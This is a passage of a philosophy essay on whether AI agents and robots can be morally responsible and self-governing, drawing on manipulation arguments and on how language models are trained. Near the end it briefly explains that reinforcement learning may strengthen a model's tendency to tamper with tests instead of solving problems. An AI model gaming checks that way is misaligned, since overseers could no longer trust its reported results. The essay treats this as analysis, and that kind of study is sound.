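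The philosopher J. R. Lucas, whom Gounaris and Kosteletos cite, argued in 1961 that people have an advantage over machines. Kurt Gödel had shown that for any consistent system of rules capable of basic arithmetic, there is a true statement the system cannot prove. Lucas claimed that a human can see that this statement is true. The usual reply is that we can see this only if we know that the system is consistent. If our minds worked by such a system, we might have no way of knowing that it is consistent.

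Even if Lucas was right, it is hard to see how this would affect responsibility for a broken wrist. We can blame the courier even though he can't solve the halting problem.

### The coach and the programmer

Dennett's discussion of chess depends on a narrower comparison, between Deep Blue's designers and Kasparov's teachers. Gounaris and Kosteletos see a dilemma in this comparison. Either it assumes the likeness it should prove, or it claims only that the designers are related to the computer as a coach is to a pupil. They argue that these relationships differ, because a pupil can ignore her coach's advice, whereas a computer depends much more closely on its designers' commands, and nothing in coaching corresponds to the program.

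Dennett's best reply is that he needs only one similarity between Deep Blue and Kasparov, which is that they each found their own moves. We can accept this similarity without accepting that the computer is like a human in any other respect.

He could add that the point about commands compares the wrong things. Deep Blue can't ignore its program, but the program is part of Deep Blue and corresponds to Kasparov's trained brain, which Kasparov can't ignore either. The designers' work before the match corresponds to coaching. They determined how Deep Blue would search and evaluate positions, but they didn't know from this what it would play.

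Deep Blue's designers still did more than a coach does, because they also gave it its aim, whereas a pupil usually already wants to win. Whether this difference matters depends on what autonomy requires. Gounaris and Kosteletos also argue that the analogy does not hold for machines that program themselves, since these would not need a human programmer. That is true, but it hardly helps the sceptic, because there would then be no human programmer who might claim the credit.

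### Corporations

Being human is not enough for moral responsibility, since newborns are human but are not responsible for what they do. It does not seem to be necessary either. *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) gives the example of a chemicals company that dumps untreated waste in a river to save money. We tend to blame the company and not only its staff, even though the company has no body or brain of its own.

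In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set out three conditions for holding an agent responsible, which Dai quotes in full. The agent must face a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong. It must have the understanding and evidence to make moral judgments about the options. It must also have the control needed to choose between them. List and Pettit regard these conditions as necessary and, together, sufficient.

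Courtenage explains how a company can meet these conditions. Its policies can define what counts as harm, its committees can weigh harm to a river against the cost of cleaner disposal, and its managers can carry out the committees' decisions. List and Pettit use a puzzle about voting to answer the objection that all of this is just people making decisions. Suppose a car company's policy is to sell a new model if its board decides that the brakes are safe enough and that customers need the car this year.

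| | Are the brakes safe enough? | Do customers need the car this year? | Should we sell it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Director 2 | yes | no | no |
| Director 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The directors vote on the first two questions separately, and both pass. The company therefore sells the car, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. If the brakes fail, we can't explain the decision by saying that most of the board wanted to sell. The company reached its own decision through its procedure. The directors may still share the blame, since they could have changed the procedure when they saw where it led.

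In *Artificial agents among us*, Laukyte (2017) argues that if artificial agents meet the conditions under which we give groups rights and responsibilities, it would be inconsistent to refuse them the same recognition just because they aren't human. She notes that List and Pettit themselves seem to reject the parallel, but thinks this is because they had a very simple robot in mind. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List takes the parallel much further, tentatively defending the view that AI systems, like corporations, could be responsible moral agents under certain conditions. He also proposes that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if somebody else has taken on the liability.

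Dai doubts that AI systems have the required control, because a system that judges one action better than another may be unable to do the better one. This is a good objection to blaming a chatbot, which can advise a hospital not to postpone an operation but can't stop the hospital from doing so. It is a weaker objection to blaming the scheduling program, which itself postpones the operation.

The judgment condition is harder for a machine to meet. Laukyte would accept that an agent can make moral judgments if we can infer from how it treats outcomes that it grasps their significance, even if it has no real mental states. This seems reasonable for a company, because the people who write and apply its policies know what harm is. Courtenage accepts that companies are responsible but denies that most machines are, on the grounds that companies have human members. So companies show that a responsible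 agent need not be a human being, but it may still need to include human beings.

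## Autonomy as independence and autonomy as self-government

Engineers call a delivery robot autonomous when nobody is steering it, whereas moral philosophers usually call a person autonomous when she governs herself by acting on reasons or values that are her own. Gounaris and Kosteletos complain that AI researchers often start with the engineer's meaning, then forget it and make claims about their machines that only the philosopher's meaning would support.

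### Operating without human control

A system is technically autonomous when it operates without step-by-step human control. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, as opposed to a remote-controlled one. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, similarly separates autonomous robots from telerobots, which people operate from a distance. His examples of telerobots include the Predator drone and NASA's Mars rovers, and his simplest example of an autonomous robot is a vacuum cleaner that navigates a floor on its own.

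Technical autonomy comes in degrees and depends on the task. The delivery robot keeps its balance without help and usually finds its own way round a pram, but a dispatcher chooses its destination. If the supervisor steers it by joystick for a minute, its steering is not autonomous for that minute, though it still balances by itself. Calling a machine autonomous is therefore incomplete unless we specify whom it is independent of, in which task and when.

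The difference between the two senses of autonomy can be large in weapons. Gounaris and Kosteletos explain that a missile may count as autonomous because it is "fire and forget", meaning it stays locked on a target a human operator chose. They also cite a 2011 British Ministry of Defence document that describes systems able to understand instructions and intentions, consider alternatives and act in ways nobody can foresee.

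Responsibility doesn't obviously require technical autonomy. Suppose a nurse carries out a procedure while a doctor dictates every step over the phone. If the doctor dictates a dose that the nurse knows is fatal, and the nurse gives it, she is to blame even though she was following instructions. Someone could reply that the doctor didn't really control her, because she could have refused. But the ability to refuse for a good reason is part of self-government, and the delivery robot could operate all day without it.

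Technical autonomy isn't sufficient for responsibility either. Gounaris and Kosteletos imagine an ordinary car whose brakes have failed. The driver no longer controls it, but nobody thinks the car has become an agent. They suggest that we don't consider blaming it because we are sure it has no cognition, whereas we suspect that a "smart" car might. The example refutes only the crudest view, that anything is autonomous if no human controls it. A defender of technical autonomy can answer that a car rolling downhill isn't operating at all, and so isn't operating by itself.

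A missile that selects its own target is a better counterexample. Suppose an army launches one to circle over an area, compare radar signals with a stored list and attack the first match. It mistakes a civilian airport's weather radar for an air-defence battery and kills two technicians. The missile was carrying out a task, and no human chose the airport. Yet we would ask who compiled the list and who launched the weapon so close to an airport. If all these people had taken all reasonable care, there might be a responsibility gap, but the missile wouldn't become responsible by default, because clearing the humans of blame wouldn't give it any new ability.

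Anyone who blames autonomous weapons will reject this verdict, but they would have to explain why they don't blame many other things. Sullins, who wants to count some robots as moral agents, points out that bacteria, ecosystems and computer viruses are also not under anyone's direct control. He concludes that this kind of autonomy is not enough by itself for moral agency.

### Moral agency without mental states

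Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) gives the best-known account of moral agency that requires more than independence but not a mind. A program that buys supplies for a hospital could have all three properties that make something an agent in their "mind-less morality".

| Property | Definition | The purchasing program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interactivity | It responds to a stimulus by changing its state | A ward uses up its gloves, and the program updates its stock records |
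| Autonomy | It can change its state without a stimulus | It begins a review of prices that nobody requested |
| Adaptability | It can change the rules by which its state changes | After several late deliveries, it changes how it ranks suppliers |

Whether a system has these properties depends on which of its features an observer takes into account. Floridi and Sanders call such a choice of features a level of abstraction. Consider a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Someone who watches a single game sees it follow fixed rules, but over fifty games an observer sees it change how it plays, so at this level it is adaptable. An engineer who can read the whole program, including the rule for updating the other rules, may again see only a fixed procedure.

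On this account, an agent is a moral agent if it can do good or evil, even if it has no beliefs, feelings or free will. To evaluate it, we set a threshold on the features we are observing. The agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the hospital's threshold for a product is two infections per thousand patients. The purchasing program is good as long as everything it buys stays within that limit, and evil once it buys a product with a rate of three per thousand.

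Floridi and Sanders separate this kind of moral agency from moral responsibility. They suggest that a rescue dog can be the source of a good act even if we don't think the dog is morally responsible for it. They call such an agent accountable, meaning that we can identify it as the source of some good or evil and take measures against it, such as by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. Accountability in Watson's sense is much stronger, since it includes being open to blame.

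The threshold does not allow for excuses. If a manufacturer falsifies its infection data, a program that buys the product violates the threshold, and so does a careful human buyer who believes the data. Floridi and Sanders could add what the buyer knew to the features under observation. They would then need to explain what it means for a program to know something, which is the sort of question their approach was meant to avoid.

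It is also unclear which level of abstraction to use. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) looks at programs from the designer's level as well as the user's, and argues that a program following a table it can't modify is not a moral agent at the designer's level and that its designer is responsible for what it does. As Sullins reports, Floridi and Sanders fairly answer that at a low enough level we would see only the mechanical workings of our own bodies and couldn't call ourselves agents either. But this answer doesn't tell us which level to use when assigning blame, and the user and the designer may reach opposite conclusions about the same program.

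A more basic objection is that Floridi and Sanders have changed the meaning of "moral agent". Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, regards accountability, in the sense that makes praise and censure appropriate, as central to the term. If he is right, an agent that can do evil but can't deserve blame for it is not a moral agent.

In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) complains that people treat deep-seated intuitions as the final test of ideas in ethics, though elsewhere they accept surprising results, such as that whales are not fish. The comparison doesn't help him much here. Biologists who reclassified whales had discovered something about the same animals that sailors had called fish. Floridi and Sanders have set aside the question of who was to blame. They haven't discovered that interactivity, autonomy and adaptability are what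 we were looking for when we asked it.

Floridi and Sanders can more plausibly defend their account as useful. It lets a hospital say that a program is doing evil, and switch it off, without first finding a guilty human or deciding whether the program has a mind. But the hospital could do this without calling the program a moral agent. Brey (2014) proposes the term "moral factors" for artefacts and other parts of a network that have moral implications. Both terms leave open whether a program could ever deserve blame, so Floridi and Sanders could be right about everything they claim without giving us a reason to blame one.

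### Sullins on robots

Sullins builds on this approach but wants to show that some robots could have responsibilities like those of capable adults. He asks three questions about a robot:

1. Is it significantly autonomous, in the engineering sense, from its programmers, operators and users?
2. Is its behaviour so complex that we have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm?
3. Can we make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to someone else?

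Sullins considers a robot a moral agent if the answer to all three questions is yes at a reasonable level of abstraction. His example is a robot nurse that acts as if it believes it has a duty to care for its patients. The robot may only appear to hold this belief, and it need not be conscious or a person. Sullins thought that no robot available in 2006 came close to being such a nurse. When simpler machines cause harm in police work or war, he assigns most of the blame to their owners and operators, as we do with guard dogs.

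Sullins's third condition seems to conflate two kinds of responsibility. A robot nurse could have the job of checking on patients every hour, and be responsible for it in the way that the supervisor is responsible for watching the delivery robots. If a human nurse neglects that job, we usually blame her, but we do so because she could have understood why the patients needed her. The job determines what we can blame her for, but it doesn't make her the kind of being we can blame. Sullins's other two conditions, which concern independence and apparent intentions, don't clearly do so either.

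Sullins also answers Selmer Bringsjord, who argues that no robot can have a will of its own. Bringsjord's laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold a globe, representing a good act, or to drop it, representing a bad one. PERI's program determines which it does. Adding a random element would make PERI unpredictable, but chance would then determine the action, and PERI still wouldn't have chosen freely. Sullins replies that culture, education and brain chemistry shape our choices too, so by this standard humans might not choose freely either.

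His reply works against anyone who demands choices without prior causes. But PERI also differs from us in a way that has nothing to do with causes. A person holding a valuable globe could see that dropping it would distress the owner and hold on for that reason, whereas PERI cannot take the owner's distress into account.

### Three versions of self-government

Suppose a hospital board tells a buyer to cut the cost of supplies by a tenth. She finds she can do this only by switching to a cheaper catheter that will give more patients infections. Philosophers disagree about what it would take for her to govern herself here.

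For Immanuel Kant, an autonomous will gives itself its own law, but that law can't be arbitrary. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that we should act only on principles that we could will as laws for everyone. The buyer's principle might be "I will harm the people in my care if it saves my employer money". She could hardly will that everyone act on it, since she will need care herself one day. If she refuses to buy the catheters because she sees this, she is governing herself. Kant would call it heteronomy if she refused only for fear of a lawsuit, because something other than her own reason would then determine what she does.

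Kant's view seems to imply that nobody is responsible for doing wrong. A buyer who orders the catheters to earn a bonus isn't following the moral law, so she isn't autonomous, and if responsibility requires autonomy, she isn't responsible. Henry Sidgwick raised this problem in the nineteenth century. The usual solution is that responsibility requires the capacity to act on the moral law, whether or not the agent uses it. The buyer could have refused, so we can blame her.

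Harry Frankfurt's 1971 version relies on desires about desires and doesn't mention a moral law. The buyer wants to please the board, and she also wants to spare the patients. If she further wants her concern for the patients to move her to act, and it does, she has the will she wants. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for a being that has no preferences about which of its desires should move it to act. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what it wants. A purchasing program that aimed to save money but had no attitude towards that aim would be a wanton, however carefully it planned.

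Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the agent more than any other desire does. He thought an agent's values represent her, while others have suggested her long-term plans or the things she cares about. Gounaris and Kosteletos group these views together because on all of them an agent controls an action only if the motive for it fits some mental state that represents her own point of view. They argue that we can't test a machine for autonomy until we know which mental state to look for. This is a real difficulty, but a wanton program would fail on most of these proposals, so we can sometimes reach a verdict without choosing between them.

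Fischer and Ravizza ask how the process that leads to an act, which they call a mechanism, would respond if the reasons were different. They divide reasons-responsiveness into recognising reasons and acting on them. The buyer must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral. For example, if she sees a reason to refuse when the catheters would infect one patient in a hundred, she should see a stronger reason when they would infect one in ten. The standard for acting on reasons is lower, so that weak-willed people don't escape blame. The same mechanism need only lead her to refuse in at least one possible situation where she has sufficient reason to.

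Fischer and Ravizza focus on the mechanism that actually produces an act, so they can explain why Jones is responsible even though Black would have stopped him from doing otherwise. Jones's own deliberation produced the act, and that deliberation could respond to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which is harder to establish if a designer installed it.

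The three versions often disagree about whether an agent is self-governing.

| Agent | Kant (as a capacity) | Frankfurt | Fischer and Ravizza |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A buyer refuses because patients would suffer, and is glad that this moves her | yes | yes | yes |
| A buyer orders the catheters for a bonus, and wishes that money didn't move her | yes | no | yes, if a strong enough reason would have stopped her |
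| A buyer happily puts money first and can't see harm to patients as a reason | no | yes | no |
| A program minimises costs and has no data on patients | no | no | no |

### Indoctrination and the need for self-government

The buyer who is ashamed of taking the bonus is a counterexample to the claim that responsibility requires Frankfurt's kind of self-government. She acts on a desire she doesn't want to act on, and we still blame her. We would excuse her only if the desire were impossible to resist, as an addict's might be. The buyer who can't see harm as a reason raises doubts about whether endorsement is enough, for the same reason Wolf's JoJo does. If some form of self-government is necessary, reasons-responsiveness or the Kantian capacity is a better candidate.

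Gounaris and Kosteletos say that autonomy is "by definition a precondition for moral responsibility". Later they report that most philosophical accounts deny full autonomy to people who have been brainwashed or indoctrinated, but that we usually still hold these people morally responsible for what they do. Such people would be counterexamples to the first claim, so both claims can't be right if "autonomy" means the same thing in each.

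The simplest solution is to say that responsibility requires only some autonomy. Indoctrinated people may lack full autonomy and still have enough to be responsible. The chapter's wording allows this, but Gounaris and Kosteletos would then need to say how much autonomy is enough, and they admit that they have no such threshold.

A more promising approach distinguishes having values of one's own from being able to respond to reasons. Suppose Lena grew up in a sect that considers medicine a sin, and she pours away her diabetic neighbour's insulin. The sect never let her compare its values with any others, so on many theories her values aren't really her own. But perhaps she would have left the insulin alone if the neighbour's child had begged her to, or if she had realised that the neighbour would die that night. If so, she can respond to moral reasons, and it makes sense to blame her at least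 to some extent. On this reading, indoctrination deprives people of values of their own, but the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires is the ability to respond to reasons.

If nothing of this sort could have stopped her, we might deny that she is responsible. Dennett says much the same about brainwashing. Someone who joined the sect as an adult, knowing what it taught, might be responsible for joining even if he can no longer think for himself.

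Gounaris and Kosteletos could also give up the claim that autonomy is necessary by definition. They conclude that the relation between autonomy and moral status changes from case to case, and they count this against using autonomy as a criterion. But the change may come from using the word "autonomy" in different senses. If the word means whatever control responsibility requires, then no indoctrinated person can be responsible without autonomy. If it means living by values that one has chosen freely, then Lena's case suggests that responsibility doesn't require it.

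### Recent verdicts on AI agents

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that some current AI systems already have a kind of free will. These agents combine a language model with memory, planning and a way of carrying out plans, and they can set themselves goals, break them into steps and revise the steps when something goes wrong. Martela says free will requires intentional agency, genuine alternatives and control over one's actions. Drawing on Dennett and Christian List, he counts an agent as having "functional" free will if we need to assume these three things to understand and predict its behaviour. As ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains, this definition sets aside whether anyone is "truly free".

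One of his examples is Voyager, a program that plays the building game Minecraft. It proposes its own next task, writes code to carry it out, and tries again if the code fails. If it has wood but no stone, it may set out to make a pickaxe. We can predict this by asking what Voyager is trying to do and what its options are, whereas tracing the billions of numbers in its language model would be hopeless. His other example is an imaginary assassin drone that works out for itself how to reach its victim.

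Functional free will is weaker than any of the three versions of self-government. The drone could have goals, options and control over its movements without being able to see the victim's death as a reason to turn back, and without any attitude towards its own goals. Martela treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, so he doesn't claim that such agents are morally responsible. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he compares AI to someone approaching adulthood and says that its developers need to know enough moral philosophy to teach it to choose well.

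Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, addresses blame more directly by applying reasons-responsiveness to language models, and concludes that systems able to reason about themselves can have degrees of free will. Fischer and Ravizza's account suggests how to test whether a model responds to reasons. Researchers could put a language-model agent in charge of a simulated hospital's purchasing, tell it to cut costs, and vary only the number of patients whom a cheaper catheter would infect. A responsive agent should become more reluctant to order the catheter as that number rises. It should not change its order when the researchers merely reword the instructions, though many models changed their verdicts when dilemmas were reworded.

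Formosa and colleagues set a much higher standard. They say autonomous agents must act on values that are authentically theirs and have certain skills and attitudes, including critical self-reflection and self-respect. Such agents can generate and revise their own goals, choose from an adequate range of valuable options, and question the principles that guide them. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values on these systems that they can't critically revise. They also think a language model can't develop self-respect, even if it writes "I respect myself".

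Some parts of this standard have more to do with running one's own life than with being open to blame. Formosa and colleagues use Joseph Raz's example of a man trapped in a pit to show why a range of good options matters. The man can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later, so he isn't directing his life in any meaningful sense. But if he stole water from another prisoner in the pit, we could blame him. Likewise, someone with no self-respect can be to blame for a lie. So an AI system could fall well short of full autonomy without being exempt from blame for that reason, though being unable to question its principles would be a more serious obstacle to blaming it.

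Martela is therefore partly measuring something different from Formosa and colleagues, but they also disagree about a premise. Martela assumes that if we can't explain a system's behaviour well without attributing goals and choices to it, then it has goals and choices in the sense that matters for free will. Formosa and colleagues reject this, calling the goal-directedness we see when we take Dennett's approach to AI systems "more apparent than real", again because designers set the objectives.

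The premise combines two claims, that the system has goals and that the goals are its own. Voyager's success at finding and completing tasks is good evidence for the first. Its designers gave it the overall aim of exploring and discovering as much as it could, but they didn't tell it to make a pickaxe when it did. It is hard to explain what Voyager does next if its goal of making one is only apparent. Formosa and colleagues have a stronger case against the second claim, provided that an aim can't be an agent's own if somebody else chose it. On that condition, Lena's aim isn't her own either, because her sect chose it.

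## Whether a designed and trained agent can govern itself

A company builds a delivery robot because it wants groceries delivered. The robot may find a route that no engineer thought of, but it is on the street only because the company gave it that aim. Many people conclude that whatever it does in pursuit of the aim is the company's doing. Gounaris and Kosteletos put this objection by saying that every machine is a "machine for…" something. It can't postpone its task to have a coffee or read a book, because the task is built into what it is. They think AI researchers would find it hard even to conceive of an intelligent machine with no particular goals.

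Something's purpose can differ from the goals it pursues. A couple might have a child so that somebody will take over the farm, and the child might have no interest in farming. A company might build a chatbot to make money without the chatbot trying to make any. So the objection that a designed machine can't govern itself holds only if the goals it actually pursues came from its makers and it can't give them up, not merely if someone made it for a reason.

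Gounaris and Kosteletos then concede that people also receive goals from outside. Religious orders, political youth clubs and armies train their members for a purpose, and families do the same less openly. Parents even have their own reasons for having a child. At some level of outside influence, we would call the process programming rather than upbringing, but nobody has identified that level. Until someone does, Gounaris and Kosteletos think they have no right to distinguish humans from machines by saying that programmers give machines their goals.

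Responsibility probably depends on how a person was influenced rather than how much. Eighteen years in a devout family shape a person far more than one session with a hypnotist who makes him steal a wallet. Yet we would excuse the theft, but not everything the devout child did as an adult. The hypnotist's influence seems worse because it gives the man no chance to consider what he is doing. Philosophers of free will have examined this difference with imaginary cases in which somebody manipulates or designs a person.

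### Plum and Ernie

Derk Pereboom tells four stories in which a Professor Plum kills a woman named White for selfish reasons. In each of them Plum deliberates, can generally respond to moral reasons, and isn't in the grip of an irresistible desire. In the first story, neuroscientists manipulate his brain just before he decides. In the second, they program him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, so that he will one day decide to kill White. In the third, his family and community train him to be selfish while he is too young to resist. In the fourth, nobody interferes with him, but he lives in a deterministic world, where earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything that happens. Pereboom argues:

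1. Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him as he decides.
2. No difference between one story and the next could make him responsible in the later one if he wasn't in the earlier one.
3. So Plum is not responsible in the fourth story, and in a deterministic world nobody else is responsible either.

In defence of the second premise, Pereboom says it seems irrelevant whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the murder.

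Alfred Mele's zygote argument has only one story. Diana knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and all its laws. She assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary, choosing its atoms so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain act thirty years later. Mele leaves the act open, so let it be burning down a barn for the insurance money. Ernie has excellent self-control, thinks it over and judges that burning the barn is best. The argument is:

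1. Ernie is not responsible for burning down the barn, because of how Diana made him.
2. As far as responsibility is concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way an ordinary zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, have to reject a premise of each argument. Those who take a hard line say that the manipulated or designed person is responsible, as Mele expects compatibilists to say about Ernie. Those who take a soft line accept that the person isn't responsible but point to a relevant difference between that person and ordinary people. Demetriou (2010) defends a soft-line reply to Pereboom in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*.

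Both arguments make it hard to blame the human courier and excuse the robot. As the *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* explains, Pereboom is sceptical about free will in general, so he would excuse the courier too. To excuse only the robot, one needs a soft-line reply that works for machines.

### The argument from an engineered history

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that a robot might not be responsible because of how it acquired its capacities, even if it had every capacity that sceptics say robots lack, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on its own values. They grant the robot all of these because sceptics usually name some missing capacity, and roboticists then promise to build it into the next generation.

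They begin with human groups, which people also create for a purpose. In earlier work, Mäkelä argued that the members control the core of a group's values and that it would therefore be unfair to hold the group responsible in its own right. This directly challenges List and Pettit's view of companies. But the argument doesn't fully apply to robots, because a robot can act without continuous human control, whereas a group can act only through its members.

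Hakli and Mäkelä therefore turn to another of Mele's examples. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean hires brainwashers to instil Ann's values in Beth and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now psychologically alike in all relevant respects.

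A new robot has no earlier values for anyone to erase, so it isn't obviously like Beth. Mele covers this possibility by imagining a devil who creates an agent with certain values already in place and no way of shedding them. He regards these values as compelled, even though the devil didn't override anything. Hakli and Mäkelä think every robot is in this position. It may learn to do things that its designers never predicted, but it needs an objective to learn anything at all, such as a reward function, which scores how well it is doing. Their argument can be set out as follows:

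1. An agent is responsible only if it is autonomous, at least in some measure.
2. An agent is not autonomous in acting on a value that it cannot shed, unless it arranged this for itself.
3. Whatever a robot does is rooted in such a value, because it would do nothing without an objective that somebody programmed.
4. So a robot's responsibility for what it does is undermined.

The exception in the second premise covers people like a smoker who pays a hypnotist to make her permanently disgusted by cigarettes.

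Hakli and Mäkelä accept that genes and upbringing may determine a human's character. But they say the kind of determination matters, and that engineering a robot is closer to brainwashing Beth than to bringing up a child. They offered this to explain a common intuition. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they go further and claim that robots cannot be autonomous in the relevant sense because they are products of engineering.

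The second premise seems to apply to people as well, especially since Hakli and Mäkelä follow Mele in saying that compulsion doesn't have to come from an agent. Nobody chose to like sugar or to want company, and nobody can simply stop. But a well-fed courier who steals a cake can't excuse himself by saying he never chose to like sugar. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that people have many such desires, which compete with one another and with what they have learned to value, whereas everything a robot does serves one objective. That would be an important difference if the claim about the robot is true.

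### Present structure

Harry Frankfurt writes that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts", and he sees no paradox in a manipulator creating a morally free agent. Gary Watson similarly finds it hard to see why being determined by another person should threaten freedom if being determined by nature does not. Dennett takes a similar view, holding that a HAL with an invented past has the same moral standing as one with a real past. If they are right, a robot with the right internal structure can govern itself, whoever built it.

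They must then say that Beth is responsible as soon as the brainwashers have finished, which many philosophers find hard to believe. John Martin Fischer avoids this by treating manipulation and design differently. The brainwashers replaced values that Beth already had, but when neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life, he has no earlier values for them to replace. Fischer concludes that Plum's way of reasoning is his own in the second story, though not in the first.

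Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, objects that Hakli and Mäkelä have not answered philosophers like Frankfurt and Fischer. Hakli and Mäkelä answer the comparison with upbringing by saying that determined agents can still be autonomous if their choices come from authentic goals and values. Frankfurt and Fischer agree that determined agents can be autonomous, but they think that designed agents can be responsible too. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need to explain why being designed is worse than having an ordinary human origin.

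### Gudmunsen's condition and his evolved agents

Gudmunsen tries to supply the reason using the idea of a causal source, which he borrows from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. The causal source of an act is, roughly, the cause most reliably connected with it across different circumstances. If you go home after deciding to, the source is normally your decision, because you would have stayed out if you had decided to. In Ernie's case the source is Diana's action, because if she had wanted something else to happen, she would have made a different man. Gudmunsen proposes that an agent is not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the causal source of it, whether or not the other agent intended the result.

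Ordinary people mostly pass this test. Parents decide to have a child, but chance and biology settle which genes it gets. Upbringing may be the source of some habits, but not of most of what a person does. Someone indoctrinated by a cult from birth might fail. On this proposal, influence becomes programming when other agents are the source of a large enough share of what someone does. That is one answer to Gounaris and Kosteletos's question about where the line falls, although "large enough" is vague.

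Gudmunsen defines design in a similar way, as giving an agent a function that explains much of its behaviour. A geneticist who edits one gene to protect an embryo from cancer has not designed the resulting person, because the edit explains little of that person's behaviour. Dogs are a borderline case because breeders selected many of the traits that explain how dogs behave.

| | Beth, after the brainwashing | An agent designed from the start |
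| --- | --- | --- |
| Frankfurt and Watson | responsible | responsible if it has the right structure |
| Fischer | not responsible | can be responsible |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | not responsible | not responsible if it is a robot |
| Gudmunsen (2023) | not responsible | usually not responsible |

The weak point of Gudmunsen's proposal is that it excuses people only when another agent is involved. Gudmunsen accepts that Beth would meet his condition for autonomy if she passed through an electrical field that happened to rearrange her brain exactly as the brainwashers would have. But she would have lost the same values just as suddenly, with no more chance to think about it. Fischer asks why another agent's presence should matter at all if that agent intended nothing. The condition seems better suited to determining whether someone else is to blame than whether Beth governs herself.

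Gudmunsen thinks that all existing artificial systems fail his condition, and that any built with the usual machine learning methods will too, because they would have behaved differently if their designers had wanted something different. Aiming to build an autonomous machine doesn't avoid this problem, because the designers would still choose the parts that determine what it can do. Letting the machine draw its desires at random from a list doesn't avoid it either, because somebody has to write the list.

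Gudmunsen suggests letting artificial agents evolve. Artificial life researchers create simulated worlds in which simple digital organisms can develop. He hopes that moral agents could emerge in such a world much as our ancestors did, first developing impulses to help others (which bees have), then emotions and social skills (which chimpanzees have), and finally moral concepts. Natural selection would then be the causal source of much of their behaviour, as he thinks it is of ours.

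But somebody still has to build the simulated world. *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015) argues that an artificial agent deserves no praise or blame if outside humans supplied all its rules and all the mechanisms that supply its rules. Current evolutionary computing fails that test because a programmer specifies how candidate solutions vary and which survive. Gudmunsen agrees that such methods probably fail his own test too, and says designers would have to be careful not to determine the outcome themselves. If they leave the world alone, they may never get a moral agent, but the more precisely they recreate the conditions that produced moral concepts in humans, the more they resemble Diana, although their method is slower.

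Gudmunsen (2025) casts doubt on Hakli and Mäkelä's conclusion, arguing in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility, though such agents are much harder to design under some theories than others.

### Where a language model gets its values

Diana chooses every detail of Ernie for its effect, but no engineer designs a language model that way. Companies train models in stages, some of which resemble upbringing more closely than others.

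In pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, engineers select the text and the objective but not the model's individual opinions. This somewhat resembles growing up in a culture, except that a child has desires of her own and takes sides in the arguments she hears. After pretraining alone, a model can continue a pacifist's sermon as easily as a general's speech. It has learned a great deal about values without clearly holding any, so it has few values yet that could be called either taught or implanted.

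Fine-tuning on preferences comes closest to implantation. People, or other models, compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. The comparison by itself gives the model no reason why one answer was better, and the model can't refuse the adjustment. Small children also learn from smiles and frowns before they can understand reasons, but they soon start to ask why, and parents who want them to think for themselves try to answer.

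Fischer's distinction suggests that the order of training might matter. A first round of fine-tuning may give values to a model that had none, which makes the model more like Ernie. If a company later retrains a model with settled values so that it stops caring about something, the model is more like Beth. Someone could therefore think that a model was self-governing before retraining but not immediately afterwards.

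Companies also train models with reinforcement learning on tasks. The model attempts a problem, a program checks whether the answer is correct or the code runs, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Much of this resembles practice, which teaches a skill more than a value. It can also produce unwanted dispositions. If tampering with a test is easier than solving the problem, training may strengthen the tendency to tamper. The designers didn't plan this tendency, but that doesn't make it the model's own, just as the values Beth got from the electrical field weren't her own.

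Hakli and Mäkelä's third premise fits language models badly. They treat the reward function as a value that the robot has and can't shed. But a language model's reward changes its parameters during training, and normally isn't calculated when people use the finished model. The finished model has dispositions that the reward helped to produce, but these needn't include a desire for reward, just as a dog that learned to fetch for biscuits may come to love fetching. To apply the argument to a language model, one would have to show that the model can't shed those dispositions.

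Of the ways to train an artificial agent, written statements of character look most like education. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a long document that describes the values it wants them to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic explains most of what it asks of Claude and says it hopes Claude will come to regard these values as its own. A thoughtful parent might write something similar. But Claude can't choose to ignore the document, because training on it changes the model whether or not the reasons are good. Anthropic acknowledges that training shapes Claude's agreement with the document, so it doesn't treat that agreement as strong evidence that the document is right.

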